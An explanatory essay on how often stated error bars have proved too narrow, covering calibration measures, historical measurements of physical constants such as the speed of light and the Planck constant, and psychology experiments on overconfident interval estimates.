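# How Often Error Bars Have Been Too Narrow, and What the Record Implies for Forecasts of AI Progress

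## What an error bar promises and how to check it

An error bar is a range around an estimate that shows how far the estimate may be from the true value. Physicists attach error bars to measured constants, pollsters to survey results, demographers to population projections and, in recent years, researchers to forecasts of progress in artificial intelligence. Most error bars come with a probability. For example, an author might give a range of 90 to 110 and a 90% chance that the true value lies inside it. Anyone can check such statements once the true value, or a much better estimate of it, becomes known. People have done so for over a century and have usually found the ranges too narrow. *The Expected Value of Information and the Probability of Surprise* (Hammitt and Shlyakhter, 1999) summarizes experiments in which experts and lay people gave ranges meant to contain 98% of the true values.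 Typically, 20 to 45% of the true values fell outside the ranges, instead of the intended 2%.

### What a 90% range commits its author to

Suppose a laboratory takes 25 readings of some quantity. They average 100, with a standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance of a single reading from the average) of 10. The average varies less than a single reading, because high and low readings partly cancel. Its typical error, called the standard error, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of readings. Here that is 10/√25 = 2, so the laboratory reports 100 ± 2.

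If errors follow the bell-shaped Normal curve, an estimate lands within one standard error of the true value about 68% of the time and within 1.64 standard errors 90% of the time. The laboratory's 90% range is therefore 100 ± 3.3, or 96.7 to 103.3. This is a confidence interval, a range for a fixed quantity that comes from a procedure with a known success rate. The Particle Data Group's *Statistics* (2026), a chapter in the standard reference work of particle physics, defines coverage as the fraction of intervals that contain the true value when the experiment runs many times, and adds that such a probability has no meaning for one fixed interval. The quantity either lies between 96.7 and 103.3 or it doesn't. Anyone who issues a 90% range is therefore claiming that, in the long run, 90% of ranges made the same way should contain the true value. That 90% is called the nominal level, and coverage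 is the share that actually do.

A prediction interval is a range for a future observation, and it must be wider than the range for the average. For a 26th reading, it has to cover the full scatter of 10 as well as the error in the average, so the 90% range is roughly 100 ± 17. A reading of 107 would not be surprising, but if a far more accurate instrument measured the underlying quantity as 107, the laboratory would need to explain the discrepancy. Forecasts of populations, prices or AI capabilities need prediction intervals. An author who reports only the uncertainty in a fitted average or trend has given the wrong kind of range, even if that uncertainty is estimated correctly.

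Some specialists would qualify this commitment. In *Understanding Data Uncertainty*, Bokulich and Parker describe two views within metrology, the science of measurement. On the older view, an error bar is an estimate of how far off a result could be. On the newer one, it represents how tightly present knowledge constrains the value, so an error bar can be justified even if the result is badly wrong. A single miss is therefore excusable on the newer view, but a long run of misses is harder to excuse, because present knowledge includes how often earlier ranges failed.

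### Comparing an estimate with a later value

The normalised deviation is the distance between the earlier estimate and the later value, divided by the earlier stated standard error. With the accurate later value of 107, it is (107 − 100)/2 = 3.5. It has no units, so an analyst can pool deviations for particle masses with those for population projections. For lopsided ranges, Hammitt and Shlyakhter divide by the distance from the central estimate to the bound on the side where the true value fell, treating that distance as one standard error.

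The Normal curve supplies the yardstick. *Statistics* (2024), an earlier edition of the Particle Data Group's chapter, gives the share of cases that should fall beyond a given distance in either direction:

| Standard errors from the estimate | Share of cases beyond | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.7% | 1 in 3 |
| 2 | 4.6% | 1 in 22 |
| 3 | 0.27% | 1 in 370 |
| 5 | 0.00006% | 1 in 1.7 million |

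A deviation of 3.5 should turn up about once in 2,100 cases.

The surprise index is the share of later values in a record that fall outside the stated 98% interval, which means more than 2.3 standard errors from the old estimate. For the laboratory, that interval runs from 95.3 to 104.7, so 107 counts as a surprise. A calibrated record has an index of 2% if the later values are exact, which the calculation assumes by dividing by the old standard error alone. If the later measurement is no more accurate than the earlier one, both contribute error to the difference, and about 10% of differences will exceed 2.3 old standard errors even though nobody has understated anything. An index of 10% is therefore strong evidence of understated errors only where the later values are much more accurate than the earlier ones.

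The inflation factor is the number by which a stated interval's width must be multiplied to reach its nominal level. The laboratory's 90% range extended 3.3 either side of 100 but needed to extend 7, so it was too narrow by a factor of 2.1. One case can't settle the factor for a field, so an analyst with a long record ranks the absolute normalised deviations, finds the value that 90% of them fall below, and divides it by 1.64. If true errors are twice as large as the stated ones, 90% intervals cover 59% of outcomes, the surprise index is about 25%, and the factor is 2 at every level. Many real records instead have a heavy tail, with large deviations much more common than the Normal curve implies, so a factor that corrects the 50% intervals will be too small for the 99% ones.

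### Random and systematic error

A competent laboratory can end up 3.5 standard errors out because of systematic error. The official vocabulary that Bokulich and Parker quote separates error into two components. Random error varies unpredictably from one repetition to the next, while systematic error stays constant or varies predictably. If a scale reads 2 units heavy every time, the average of a million readings is still 2 units heavy.

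Suppose many laboratories each have their own systematic error, typically 2 units in one direction or the other, and each reports only the random part. With 25 readings, the stated standard error is 2, the real typical error is √(2² + 2²) = 2.8, and the 90% ranges cover about three quarters of the true values. With 100 readings, the stated error falls to 1 but the real one falls only to 2.2, and coverage drops to 54%. With 10,000 readings, the stated error is 0.1, the real one is still 2.0, and fewer than 7% of the ranges contain the true value. The extra readings make the estimates slightly more accurate, but they shrink the stated error much more than the real one, so the ranges miss more often. *Using repeated measurements to improve the standard uncertainty*, a leaflet from Eurachem, a European network for analytical chemistry, warns chemists about dividing the standard deviation by the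 square root of the number of observations. This is right in some cases, but in others the standard deviation should be left as it is or another formula applies.

A laboratory can correct for a scale it knows is faulty, but not for an effect nobody has recognised. The international guide to measurement uncertainty acknowledges, in a passage Bokulich and Parker reproduce, that because of such effects a small stated uncertainty does not guarantee a small error. Unrecognised effects are an obvious possible cause when new values of a constant such as the speed of light fall outside the old error bars. When physicists suspect an effect but cannot measure it, they often have to judge its size from general knowledge, so part of many physical error bars is expert opinion, much like a forecaster's range. A random error in one measurement also becomes a systematic error in every later calculation that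 uses the result.

### Sharpness and the interval score

Good coverage is easy to get with wide enough ranges. A range from zero to infinity for the world's population in 2100 is certain to contain the true figure. *Reliability and Sharpness in Border Crossing Traffic Interval Prediction* (2017) points out that widening the intervals in traffic forecasts gives high coverage but makes them useless in practice. A forecaster could even hit 90% exactly by issuing nine infinite ranges for every one of zero width.

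Intervals should also be judged on sharpness, which is how narrow they are, whatever their coverage. Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, propose that forecasters should be as sharp as they can while staying calibrated, and they use a simulation to show that calibration alone is not enough. In each of 10,000 rounds, the computer drew a "state of the weather" at random and then an outcome scattered around that state. One simulated forecaster knew the state and centred each forecast on it. Another ignored the state and issued the same long-run distribution every time. Their 90% intervals had similar coverage, at 90.0% and 90.7% of outcomes, but the first forecaster's intervals had an average width of 3.29 and the second's 4.65, because the second did not use the information about the state.

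The interval score combines the two properties in one penalty, with lower scores better. For an interval from l to u and an outcome x, *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)Calibration* (2025) gives a formula that comes to this:

score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which x falls outside the interval)

Here α is the share of misses the author allows, 0.1 for a 90% interval, and the distance is zero when x falls inside the interval. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026) spells out that at α = 0.1, each unit of width adds 1 to the penalty and each unit of distance adds 20.

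The 20 is chosen so that an honest 90% interval gets the best expected score. Moving the upper end out by one small step always adds one step of width, and it removes twenty steps of penalty whenever the outcome lies beyond. The move therefore improves the expected score as long as the chance of an outcome beyond the upper end exceeds one in twenty. The best place to stop is where that chance is 5%, and the same reasoning applies at the lower end, which leaves 90% inside the interval. Statisticians call a score with this property proper.

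With a later value of 107, the laboratory's range of 96.7 to 103.3 scores 6.6 for its width plus 20 × 3.7 for the miss, or about 81. Lower scores are better, and a more cautious range of 92 to 108 would have scored 16. Had the later value been 101, the laboratory's range would have scored 6.6 and the wider one still 16. Over many such forecasts, the narrow range scores better only if misses this bad happen less than about one time in eight.

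### How many outcomes a test needs

Suppose a forecaster gives 20 independent 90% intervals and five outcomes fall outside them, when two were expected. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would miss five or more about 4% of the time, so the record suggests overconfidence but doesn't prove it. The Clopper-Pearson method, which the Particle Data Group describes for counts of this kind, gives a 95% confidence interval of 51% to 91% for the forecaster's true coverage, the share of outcomes the ranges would contain in the long run. The record is therefore compatible with ranges that deliver the promised 90% and with ranges that contain the truth only a little more than half the time.

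The opposite mistake, failing to notice that intervals are too narrow, is just as easy to make. The table shows how often forecasters whose "90%" intervals have various true coverages would have at least five misses in 20. The last column gives the approximate number of independent outcomes needed for a four-in-five chance of detecting the shortfall, with at most a 5% risk of wrongly flagging a calibrated forecaster.

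| True coverage | Expected misses in 20 | Chance of five or more | Outcomes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 4% | – |
| 85% | 3 | 17% | 270 |
| 80% | 4 | 37% | 80 |
| 70% | 6 | 76% | 25 |
| 50% | 10 | 99% | 8 |

Gross overconfidence shows up quickly. The difference between 85% and 90% hardly ever will, outside fields like weather forecasting where outcomes arrive daily.

All of this assumes that misses are independent, which is seldom true of forecasts of economies and technologies. Twenty projections of fuel prices made just before an oil shock can all fail for one reason, so the number of separate causes behind a record matters more than the number of forecasts in it. In the extreme case, where a single event decides all 20, a calibrated forecaster giving 90% intervals has a perfect record nine times in ten and 20 misses otherwise. In milder cases, as a rule of thumb, n outcomes whose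 misses have an average pairwise correlation of r carry about as much information on coverage as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.2, twenty outcomes count as about four. Gneiting and colleagues note that such dependence often gets in the way of formal tests of calibration.

### Too narrow, or centred in the wrong place

Intervals can have low coverage because they are too narrow or because they are centred in the wrong place. Take two forecasters whose 90% intervals each cover 59% of outcomes. The first has the centre right on average but states half the true standard error, so doubling the width restores 90% coverage. The second has the right standard error but centres every forecast 1.4 standard errors too low. Moving the centres up restores 90% coverage without widening the intervals. Widening them by about 64% would also work, but the forecasts would still be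 too low.

An analyst can tell the two apart by the pattern of misses. For each outcome, the analyst notes which percentile of the forecaster's stated distribution it hit, then charts how many outcomes fell in each tenth. Good forecasts give a flat chart. Gneiting and colleagues explain that a U shape, with outcomes piled up at both ends, often means the distributions are too narrow, a hump in the middle means they are too wide, and a slope towards one end means bias. But bad forecasts can also give a flat chart, because pooling across people or topics can hide biases that run in opposite directions. The same simulation included a forecaster, borrowed from the meteorologist Thomas Hamill, who hands each task at random to one of three students. One always aims too high, one always aims too low, and the third aims correctly but overstates the spread. The pooled 90% intervals covered 89.5% of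 outcomes and the chart was nearly flat, though every forecast was wrong in some way.

A few misses on the same side are weak evidence that a forecaster's method is biased. If misses above and below are equally likely, five independent misses will all land on the same side one time in sixteen. A single shock that affects every outcome can also put them all on one side, even if the method has no lasting bias.

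## Physical constants, 1895 to 1986

Physical constants are fixed quantities such as the speed of light, the charge of the electron and the Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects. They make a good test of error bars because physicists keep measuring them with better instruments. Today's values are effectively exact compared with those from 1935, so nearly all of the difference comes from error in the older measurements.

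### Youden and the distance to the Sun

William Youden, a statistician at the US National Bureau of Standards, observed in *Systematic errors in physical constants* (1961) that when two laboratories measured the same constant, the gap between their results was almost always many times larger than the error either had stated. He thought the stated errors had very little to do with the real ones.

In 1972 Youden listed 15 determinations of the astronomical unit, the average distance from the Earth to the Sun, beginning with Simon Newcomb's of 1895 and ending with three from 1961. Cherry points out in *Measurement Error*, a teaching note on Youden's article, that each value after the first lies outside the limits set by the one before. The limits therefore failed in all 14 comparisons, including one between two values by Harold Spencer Jones, whose 1931 value fell outside his own 1928 limits.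 If the limits were only one standard error wide on each side and no measurement improved on the one before, both generous assumptions, about half of the new values would land outside the old limits by chance. Fourteen in a row would then be roughly as likely as 14 heads in a row, or 1 in 16,000.

The error bars are also too narrow in Youden's chart of 24 measurements of the speed of light, which spans about 30 years. The values spread over 3.5 km/s, yet half of the claimed errors are well under 0.5 km/s. Fifteen of the measurements came from one type of instrument, the geodimeter, and they are scattered over the whole range, so differences between methods can't fully explain the disagreement.

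A third example shows a systematic error inside a single laboratory. A Canadian team in Ottawa measured the acceleration due to gravity by timing a rule as it fell through an evacuated tube. In August 1958, 32 drops of one rule gave an average of 980.6139 cm/s², with a standard deviation of 0.0009. In December 1959, 32 drops of a second rule, calibrated just as carefully, gave 980.6124, with a standard deviation of 0.0006. Dividing by √32 gives standard errors of 0.00016 and 0.00011. The two averages differ by 0.0015, about eight times the standard error of the difference. More drops would have reduced the standard errors without bringing the averages closer together.

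Youden blamed the way physicists organised their experiments. Almost nothing changes between readings within a laboratory, but everything changes between laboratories, so nobody can tell which component caused a disagreement. He proposed varying several components together. With two rules, two clocks and two air pressures, the Ottawa team could have made 16 drops with each of four combinations, chosen so that each rule was used equally often with each clock and at each pressure. The team would still have made 64 drops in total, and could have used all of them to compare the rules, the clocks and the pressures. It would then have measured these parts of the systematic error instead of guessing them, though the design can only reveal errors in components that somebody thinks to vary.

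### The speed of light, 1935 to 1950

In the years before the Second World War, measurements of the speed of light were wrong but agreed with one another, so the errors were harder to notice than those of Youden's laboratories, whose results openly disagreed.

Albert Michelson began a new measurement of the speed of light in California in 1929 and died early in the work. Francis Pease and Fred Pearson continued it, taking almost 3,000 readings over two years, and published in 1935. Isaac's *Escape from Zanzibar* describes how two other physicists then got nearly the same answer with a quite different apparatus, which turned flickering light into an electrical signal. It also describes how Raymond Birge, a Berkeley physicist who compiled recommended values of the constants, then settled on a figure close to all of them. The speed of light is now 299,792.458 km/s by definition, so each of these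 error bars can be checked against the true value.

| Result | Value, km/s | Stated error | Distance from today's value, in stated errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michelson, Pease and Pearson, 1935 | 299,774 | 6 | 3.1 below |
| Anderson, 1937 | 299,771 | 15 | 1.4 below |
| Hüttel, 1940 | 299,771 | 10 | 2.1 below |
| Anderson, 1941 | 299,776 | 14 | 1.2 below |
| Birge's recommended value, 1941 | 299,776 | 4 | 4.1 below |
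| Essen, 1947 | 299,793 | 9 | 0.1 above |
| Bergstrand, 1949 | 299,796 | 2 | 1.8 above |
| Aslakson, 1949 | 299,792.4 | 2.4 | 0.0 |
| Bergstrand, 1950 | 299,792.7 | 0.25 | 1.0 above |

Only the first of the four pre-war experiments missed by more than 2.3 standard errors, the threshold for a surprise. But all four were low by similar amounts, so combining them reduced the stated error without reducing the real one. The recommended value was off by 4.1 times its stated error, which should happen about once in 24,000 cases.

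The ±6 in the first row was Birge's own figure. He separated the readings into a sharply peaked "good" group and a flat "bad" one, and took the error from the spread of the good group. Dividing the readings' standard deviation, 13.3 km/s, by the square root of 3,000 would have given a standard error of about 0.24 km/s. Birge's figure was 25 times larger than that, but still too small by a factor of three.

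The correction came partly from engineers. British engineers working on Oboe, a wartime radar system for bombing in poor visibility, noticed that Birge's figure gave wrong distances and that using 299,787.6 instead removed most of the discrepancy. Carl Aslakson found the same problem while adapting an American radar system for land surveying. He rechecked the equipment and the calculations. As a last resort, he calculated the speed that would fit distances surveyors had measured on the ground, and got 299,792.4. Mary Jane Camplair had separately analysed the same discrepancy for the Army Map Service and got 299,792.3.

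### Birge's ratio and the scale factor

Birge had started combining other people's measurements in 1929, with a review of 31 constants. Grégis (2018) reconstructs his method in *Assessing accuracy in measurement*. For the speed of light, Birge had three results: 299,796 ± 4 km/s from an earlier experiment of Michelson's, 299,790 ± 10 from Edward Rosa and Noah Dorsey, and 299,700 ± 30 from Jean Mercier. The ± figures are "probable errors", which give ranges with an even chance of containing the truth. Multiplying them by 1.48 gives standard errors. Birge rejected Mercier's result because he distrusted the theory behind it, and adopted Michelson's, which was 3.5 km/s too high. The value he recommended in 1941 was nearly five times as far from the truth.

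Where results agreed, Birge averaged them, weighting each by one divided by the square of its stated error, so a result with half the error counted four times as much. He checked whether the stated errors were believable by comparing them with the scatter of the results. This comparison is now called the Birge ratio.

For example, four laboratories might report 100 ± 1, 104 ± 1, 99 ± 2 and 106 ± 2, where the errors are standard errors. The weights are 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.25, which sum to 2.5, and the weighted average is 102.1. If the stated errors are right, the standard error of this average is 1/√2.5, or 0.63. The table gives each result's distance from the average.

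| Result | Distance from average | In stated errors | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 ± 1 | −2.1 | −2.1 | 4.4 |
| 104 ± 1 | +1.9 | +1.9 | 3.6 |
| 99 ± 2 | −3.1 | −1.55 | 2.4 |
| 106 ± 2 | +3.9 | +1.95 | 3.8 |

The squares add up to 14.2. Dividing by three, one less than the number of results because the average was calculated from them, gives 4.7, and the square root of that is 2.2. This ratio is around one when the error estimates are accurate. Four laboratories with accurate error estimates would get results this scattered only about once in 380 cases, so the analyst multiplies the error of the average by 2.2 and reports 102.1 ± 1.4.

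The Particle Data Group's *Review of Particle Physics* (2024) uses the same ratio and calls it the scale factor. If the factor for a set of measurements exceeds one, the group multiplies the error of the average by it and leaves the average unchanged. The group usually can't tell which experiment's error is too small, so it assumes that all the errors are too small by the same proportion. It leaves out very imprecise results when calculating the factor, since they would lower it. If the factor is very large, the group may not average the measurements at all.

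The ratio is noisy when there are only a few measurements. If four laboratories state their errors correctly, the ratio will still exceed one 39% of the time, and the analyst will widen an error bar that was already right. If all four report errors half as large as they should be, there is about a 14% chance that their results will agree closely enough for the analyst to make no correction.

The ratio also cannot detect an error shared by every result, however many results there are. If every result is 20 units too low for the same reason, the average is 20 units too low as well, and the shared error cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other. For the four pre-war measurements of the speed of light in the table above, the weighted average is 299,773.3 ± 4.6 and the ratio is 0.21. The rule therefore makes no correction, although the average is 4.2 stated errors below the true value.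 A ratio this low should have raised suspicion, because four independent laboratories with accurately stated errors would agree this closely only about 1% of the time.

The failure was even larger for the Planck constant. In 1929 Birge combined six determinations, which came from six different physical effects and agreed well, into a value of 6.547 ± 0.008 (in units of 10⁻²⁷ erg-seconds). The modern value is 6.626, which is ten of Birge's probable errors away, or 6.7 standard errors. All six methods used the charge of the electron, whose accepted value came from Robert Millikan's oil-drop experiment. *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants* (Henrion and Fischhoff 2002, reprinted from 1986) reports that Millikan's figure was off by 0.6%, or three standard deviations, because he had relied on a faulty value for the viscosity of air. In one of the six methods, the cube of the Planck constant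 is proportional to the fifth power of the charge, so a charge 0.6% too low makes the Planck constant 1% too low, which is most of the actual 1.2% error. Birge included the stated uncertainty of the charge in his final error bar, but that uncertainty was too small.

Such chains are normal, because the best value of even one constant is likely to depend on a string of results from seemingly unrelated phenomena, as Mohr and Taylor explain in *Adjusting the values of the fundamental constants*. Jesse DuMond, who carried on Birge's work, regarded consistency as the only test available to the physical sciences. He also noted in 1965 that some data always conflict with the consensus. A consistency test can identify those data but not a mistake in the consensus.

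### Henrion and Fischhoff's count

The cases so far are famous because the errors were large, so they can't show how often error bars fail in general. In 1986, Max Henrion and Baruch Fischhoff, who worked on decision analysis and the psychology of judgment, compared a wider range of historical measurements and recommended values with the best modern ones. For each set, they calculated the surprise index, which should be about 2%.

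According to later summaries of the paper, 7% of 306 estimates of particle properties fell outside their 98% intervals. The summaries also give results for seven other sets of 14 to 40 estimates each, where the share ranged from 7% to 57%, with a median of 14%. Much less than half of the values fell inside the 50% intervals, so the failures were not confined to extreme cases.

If errors are normally distributed, a surprise index of 7% means the error bars should have been 1.3 times as wide. An index of 14% means they should have been 1.6 times as wide, and an index of 57% means 4.1 times.

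The 306 particle estimates produced about 21 surprises when 6 were expected, which is hard to attribute to chance. Errors in the modern values used as the standard do not fully explain the excess either. If the old error bars were calibrated, a surprise index of 7% would require the modern values to have errors about 80% as large as the old ones, and 14% would require them to be less accurate than the old measurements. The small sets need more caution. A surprise index of 7% in a set of 14 is a single surprise, and a calibrated set of that size would have at least one about a quarter of the time. But an index of 57% means at least eight surprises even in the smallest set, where fewer than one was expected. Surprises within a set may also share a cause, as they did for the speed of light. David Bailey's later audit was broader, covering some 41,000 measurements.

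Most of these sets still came out better than the experts and lay people in the experiments that Hammitt and Shlyakhter summarized.

### Why the error bars were too narrow

Error bars were too narrow partly because of effects that nobody had recognised, such as the wrong viscosity in Millikan's calculation. But this alone doesn't explain why physicists kept allowing too little for such effects after decades of surprises. It also doesn't fit the speed of light measurements well, because different kinds of apparatus should have produced different unrecognised errors.

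Birge returned to that puzzle in 1957. Eight results, from six investigators using four completely different methods, had agreed on average twice as well as their stated errors implied, and all of them were wrong in the same direction. He argued that every precise experiment begins with faults that push the result far from the accepted value. The investigator finds and corrects these faults until the result comes close to that value, and "then he stops!" Any faults that remain are likely to be ones that bring the result near the accepted value. Physicists call this the bandwagon effect.

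The statistics support Birge's account. The results were further from the truth than their error bars allowed, so overly wide error bars can't explain why they agreed so well. Because the instruments were so different, the most likely explanation is that the experimenters shared a target, a value they expected to find. Birge may have helped to supply it. As Isaac notes, he had already suggested 299,776 ± 4 in 1934, partly from preliminary data, and he recommended exactly the same figure seven years later. Theory can also supply a target. *A selected history of expectation bias in physics* quotes the astronomer Arthur Eddington's advice not to put too much confidence in observations until theory has confirmed them.

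Henrion and Fischhoff describe another likely case besides the speed of light, this one from particle physics. Six measurements of how much certain decays violate a symmetry between matter and antimatter agreed reasonably well up to 1973. More accurate measurements since then differ from the average of those six by about seven standard deviations, and by 1986 nobody had found an explanation in the experimental procedure.

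Experimenters can guard against stopping early by hiding the answer from themselves. At Fermilab, a team measuring the magnetism of the muon, a heavy relative of the electron, had an outsider shift the rate of the experiment's clock by a secret amount. Each of six analysis groups also had its own hidden shift, applied in software. The team removed the software shifts only after every group had finished, and the clock shift only after deciding to publish. Such blinding stops people from steering towards an expected value, but it would not have revealed the faulty value Millikan used for the viscosity of air.

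Physicists also have reasons to avoid publishing wide error bars, although the evidence is less direct. Under the weighting rule, an experimenter who halves a stated error quadruples the result's weight in the recommended value. Isaac observes that measurement specialists admire colleagues for high precision, and in 1965 Richard Cohen and DuMond called deliberately generous errors an "unworthy timidity".

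Compilers of recommended values add to the problem when they discard conflicting data. In the example with four laboratories, a compiler who trusts only the 104 and the 106 will report 104.4 ± 0.9, and the Birge ratio will not reveal the conflict. One who trusts only the other two will report 99.8 ± 0.9. Barry Taylor, William Parker and Donald Langenberg, who were compilers themselves, warned in 1969 that throwing out most of the "bad" data leaves values that look more certain than they are.

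### Safe or precise uncertainties

If compilers knew that their error bars had been too narrow, they could have widened them. They argued about this at a 1970 conference at the National Bureau of Standards, in a session on whether to abolish least-squares adjustments, the technique behind recommended values. Grégis gives a full account of the exchange.

Peter Bender, an astrophysicist, wanted to keep the adjustments but stop the errors from being "systematically too small because of throwing out data". He said most users want values as close to the truth as an expert can judge, with a fair statement of the uncertainty. When two results disagree, either one may be wrong, or both may have stated errors that are too small. Bender proposed assigning a probability to each possibility and averaging over them. For example, if the results are 100 ± 1 and 106 ± 1, the compiler might give a 40% chance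 that only the first is right, 40% that only the second is, and 20% that both are too optimistic and the answer is 103 ± 3. The combined estimate would then be 103 ± 3.1. Choosing one result would have given an error of 1, even though the other was equally likely to be right.

Taylor replied that the recommended values were the least important product of an adjustment. The valuable part, he said, was the critical review, which exposes mistakes and tests theories against each other. He argued that most people who look up a constant don't need its last decimal places, and that those who do will go back to the original papers. He therefore thought the tables should serve specialists, who want the most precise values available and know that these can mislead them. He called widening the errors "an admission of defeat" that threw information away. Cohen and DuMond had also argued against it in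 1965, because an exaggerated error may hide a discrepancy that would have led to a discovery.

The history of the speed of light supports both sides. In 1950 two compilers, Joyce Bearden and Harry Watts, arbitrarily raised the error on Erik Bergstrand's latest result from 0.25 to 2 km/s to allow for unknown effects. Bergstrand was off by 0.24 km/s, so his original error estimate was about right and the allowance discarded good information. But Birge's ±4 km/s misled people who needed to know distances. Taylor's argument works best when someone will soon measure the quantity again and nothing urgent depends on the answer in the meantime. Grégis similarly argues that someone who tests drinking water for toxins or checks the strength of an aircraft wing can't wait for later physicists to correct the error.

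The institutions have mostly followed Taylor. According to Grégis, the international committee that now issues recommended constants still held broadly to his policy in 2018. Isaac reports that the international guide to measurement uncertainty rejects large arbitrary additions for unknown effects and asks authors to list each source of uncertainty separately. Beauchemin and Staley (2026), in *Uncertainty*, go further and argue that searching for possible errors is worthwhile even when it doesn't produce a number. The Particle Data Group's *History plots* (2024), which trace past values of several particle properties, offer a partial compromise. The full error bar includes the scale factor, and a thicker portion marks the error without it, so readers can see how much the group added.

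## Intervals stated by people and by language models, 1969 to 2026

An economist forecasting next year's inflation cannot calculate an error bar from repeated readings and has to state a range largely from judgment. Psychologists have tested such ranges since the 1960s, mostly with questions whose answers they can look up, so that they can check a range in minutes instead of decades.

### Alpert and Raiffa's students

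The best-known test is in *A progress report on the training of probability assessors*, by Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa of Harvard. The paper began as an unpublished draft in 1969 and went online in 2013. It examines a procedure that they and their colleagues often used in practice. For each unknown quantity, a person names a value that they think the truth has a 25% chance of falling below, then does the same for 75% and so on. The range between the 25% and 75% values is the middle-half range, which should contain half of the true values. The range between the 1% and 99% values is the 98% range.

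*Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) reviews Alpert and Raiffa's results along with similar experiments. Alpert and Raiffa's students took courses at Harvard Business School and knew the basics of decision analysis. In the first experiment, 46% of the true values fell outside the students' 98% ranges. A second group gave 99.8% ranges, and 40% of the true values fell outside them instead of 0.2%. A third group gave the minimum and maximum possible values, and 47% of the true values fell outside those. When asked for "astonishingly" low and high values, students gave ranges that excluded 38% of the true values. The students seem to have given much the same range whatever level of certainty they were asked for.

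Their middle-half ranges were also too narrow. *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50% subjective probability ranges* (2025) quotes Alpert and Raiffa's report that twice as many true values fell outside these ranges as inside.

Alpert and Raiffa then tried giving feedback. Three more groups answered ten questions, received a long report on how they had done and a plea to spread their extreme values, then answered ten new questions. Groups 2 and 3 came from the business school, and Group 4 took a course designed for other departments.

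| | True values inside the middle-half range | True values outside the 98% range |
|---|---|---|
| Promised | 50% | 2% |
| Groups 2 and 3, before feedback | 33% | 39% |
| Groups 2 and 3, after feedback | 44% | 23% |
| Group 4, before feedback | 36% | 21% |
| Group 4, after feedback | 43% | 9% |

If errors follow the Normal curve, the middle-half ranges from Groups 2 and 3 at first needed to be 1.6 times as wide, and their 98% ranges 2.7 times as wide. After feedback, the factors were 1.2 and 1.9. The plea to spread the extremes therefore improved the middle ranges more than the extremes. For a few students, Alpert and Raiffa also ignored the stated extremes, fitted a smooth curve to the three middle values, and read the 1% and 99% points off it. This produced no improvement, so poorly chosen extremes can't have been the whole problem.

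Later experiments mostly confirmed the result. McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv (2008), in *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, wrote that 90% ranges usually contain the true value 30% to 60% of the time. Ranges can be too narrow even when people make real forecasts and have relevant data. In a 1973 experiment by Thomas Brown, which Lichtenstein and colleagues describe, 31 people forecast 14 quantities, such as the US consumer price index for December 1970. Brown gave them past values of each quantity, which for the price index covered every quarter since March 1962. 42% of the outcomes fell outside the 98% ranges. For 11 of the 14 questions, a range from the lowest to the highest past value would have contained the outcome.

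### Why people state narrow ranges

One family of explanations is that intervals are too narrow because of how people search for evidence. Someone estimating the population of Burma first makes a best guess, then looks for reasons it is about right, and then moves too little above and below it to set the ends of the interval. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called the last step anchoring and adjustment.

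Another explanation is that people prefer a useful range to a safe one. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $525,000. One person had estimated $480,000 to $520,000 and another $200,000 to $800,000. Only the second range contains the price, but many people would think the first estimate was better. Mandelkern and a co-author argue that asking for an interval rewards precision in a way that other questions don't, which could make people look much more overconfident than they are.

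A third explanation is that people recall a few similar cases and treat them as if they were the whole population, as Hansson, Juslin and Winman (2003) suggest in *Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration*. This requires neither bias nor a wish to be helpful. To estimate Burma's population, a person might recall three other Asian countries and give the smallest and largest of their populations as a range that is certain to contain the answer. If Burma is a random draw from the same group, it is equally likely to rank first, second, third or fourth among the four countries, so it has only a 50% chance of falling between the smallest and largest of the other three. In general, a "100%" range based on n remembered cases contains the answer (n − 1)/(n + 1) of the time, or 75% for seven cases.

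Ranges meant to cover the middle half of a population are also too narrow when they are based on a few remembered cases. Four cases from a Normal population are on average less spread out than the population, and this alone reduces coverage from 50% to 39%. The sample is also centred in slightly the wrong place, which reduces coverage further, to 34%. The middle-half ranges given by Alpert and Raiffa's business students contained the true value 33% of the time.

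The sampling account predicts that people will be severely overconfident when they produce ranges but only slightly overconfident when they judge ranges written by others, even if they know equally little in both cases. Suppose somebody else has written down a range for Burma, and a person only has to say how likely it is to be right. The person again recalls a few countries and works out what proportion fall inside it. Small samples make this proportion erratic, but it is right on average because the range did not come from the same sample.

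Hansson and colleagues tested this with 40 students. Twenty each produced 120 ranges for the populations of randomly chosen countries, at stated probabilities of 50%, 75% and 100%. The other twenty each took one of these sets and judged the probability that each range contained the true population. Their average probability was only about 10 percentage points higher than the share of ranges that did, a significantly smaller gap than for the students who produced the ranges. When the judges later produced their own ranges for the same countries, they were about as overconfident as the first group.

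This result counts against biased search as the main cause, since people who had talked themselves into a false belief about Burma should have been overconfident in both tasks. Biased search may still explain some of the remaining 10 points, because the sampling model predicted almost none. Hansson and colleagues suggest instead that the two groups remembered many of the same countries. The experiment doesn't rule out a preference for useful ranges, which would also affect only the people who produce them. Lindskog, Winman and Juslin (2013) found evidence against that preference as a full explanation in four experiments on single best guesses, where width plays no part. Participants sometimes guessed values that they demonstrably knew to be the least likely. A model in which people draw a few cases from memory when asked fitted the answers better than one in which they already have the full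 distribution in mind.

### Experts and professionals

If people rely on a handful of remembered cases, knowing more about a subject may improve their best guesses without improving their coverage. McKenzie and colleagues put 40 questions to 92 students at the University of California, San Diego, and 43 information technology professionals. Half the questions were about the university and half about the technology industry, so each group was expert on one topic and novice on the other. On questions about percentages, the experts' 90% ranges contained 44% of the answers and the novices' 41%, a difference that could easily be chance. The experts' ranges were better centred but also narrower, and the two effects cancelled out. On questions about quantities, the experts did somewhat better than the novices, with 43% against 36%.

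People who consult experts don't expect this. McKenzie and colleagues described the percentage questions to 136 other students, who predicted that experts' intervals would contain 75% of the answers and novices' intervals 48%, which was nearly right for the novices.

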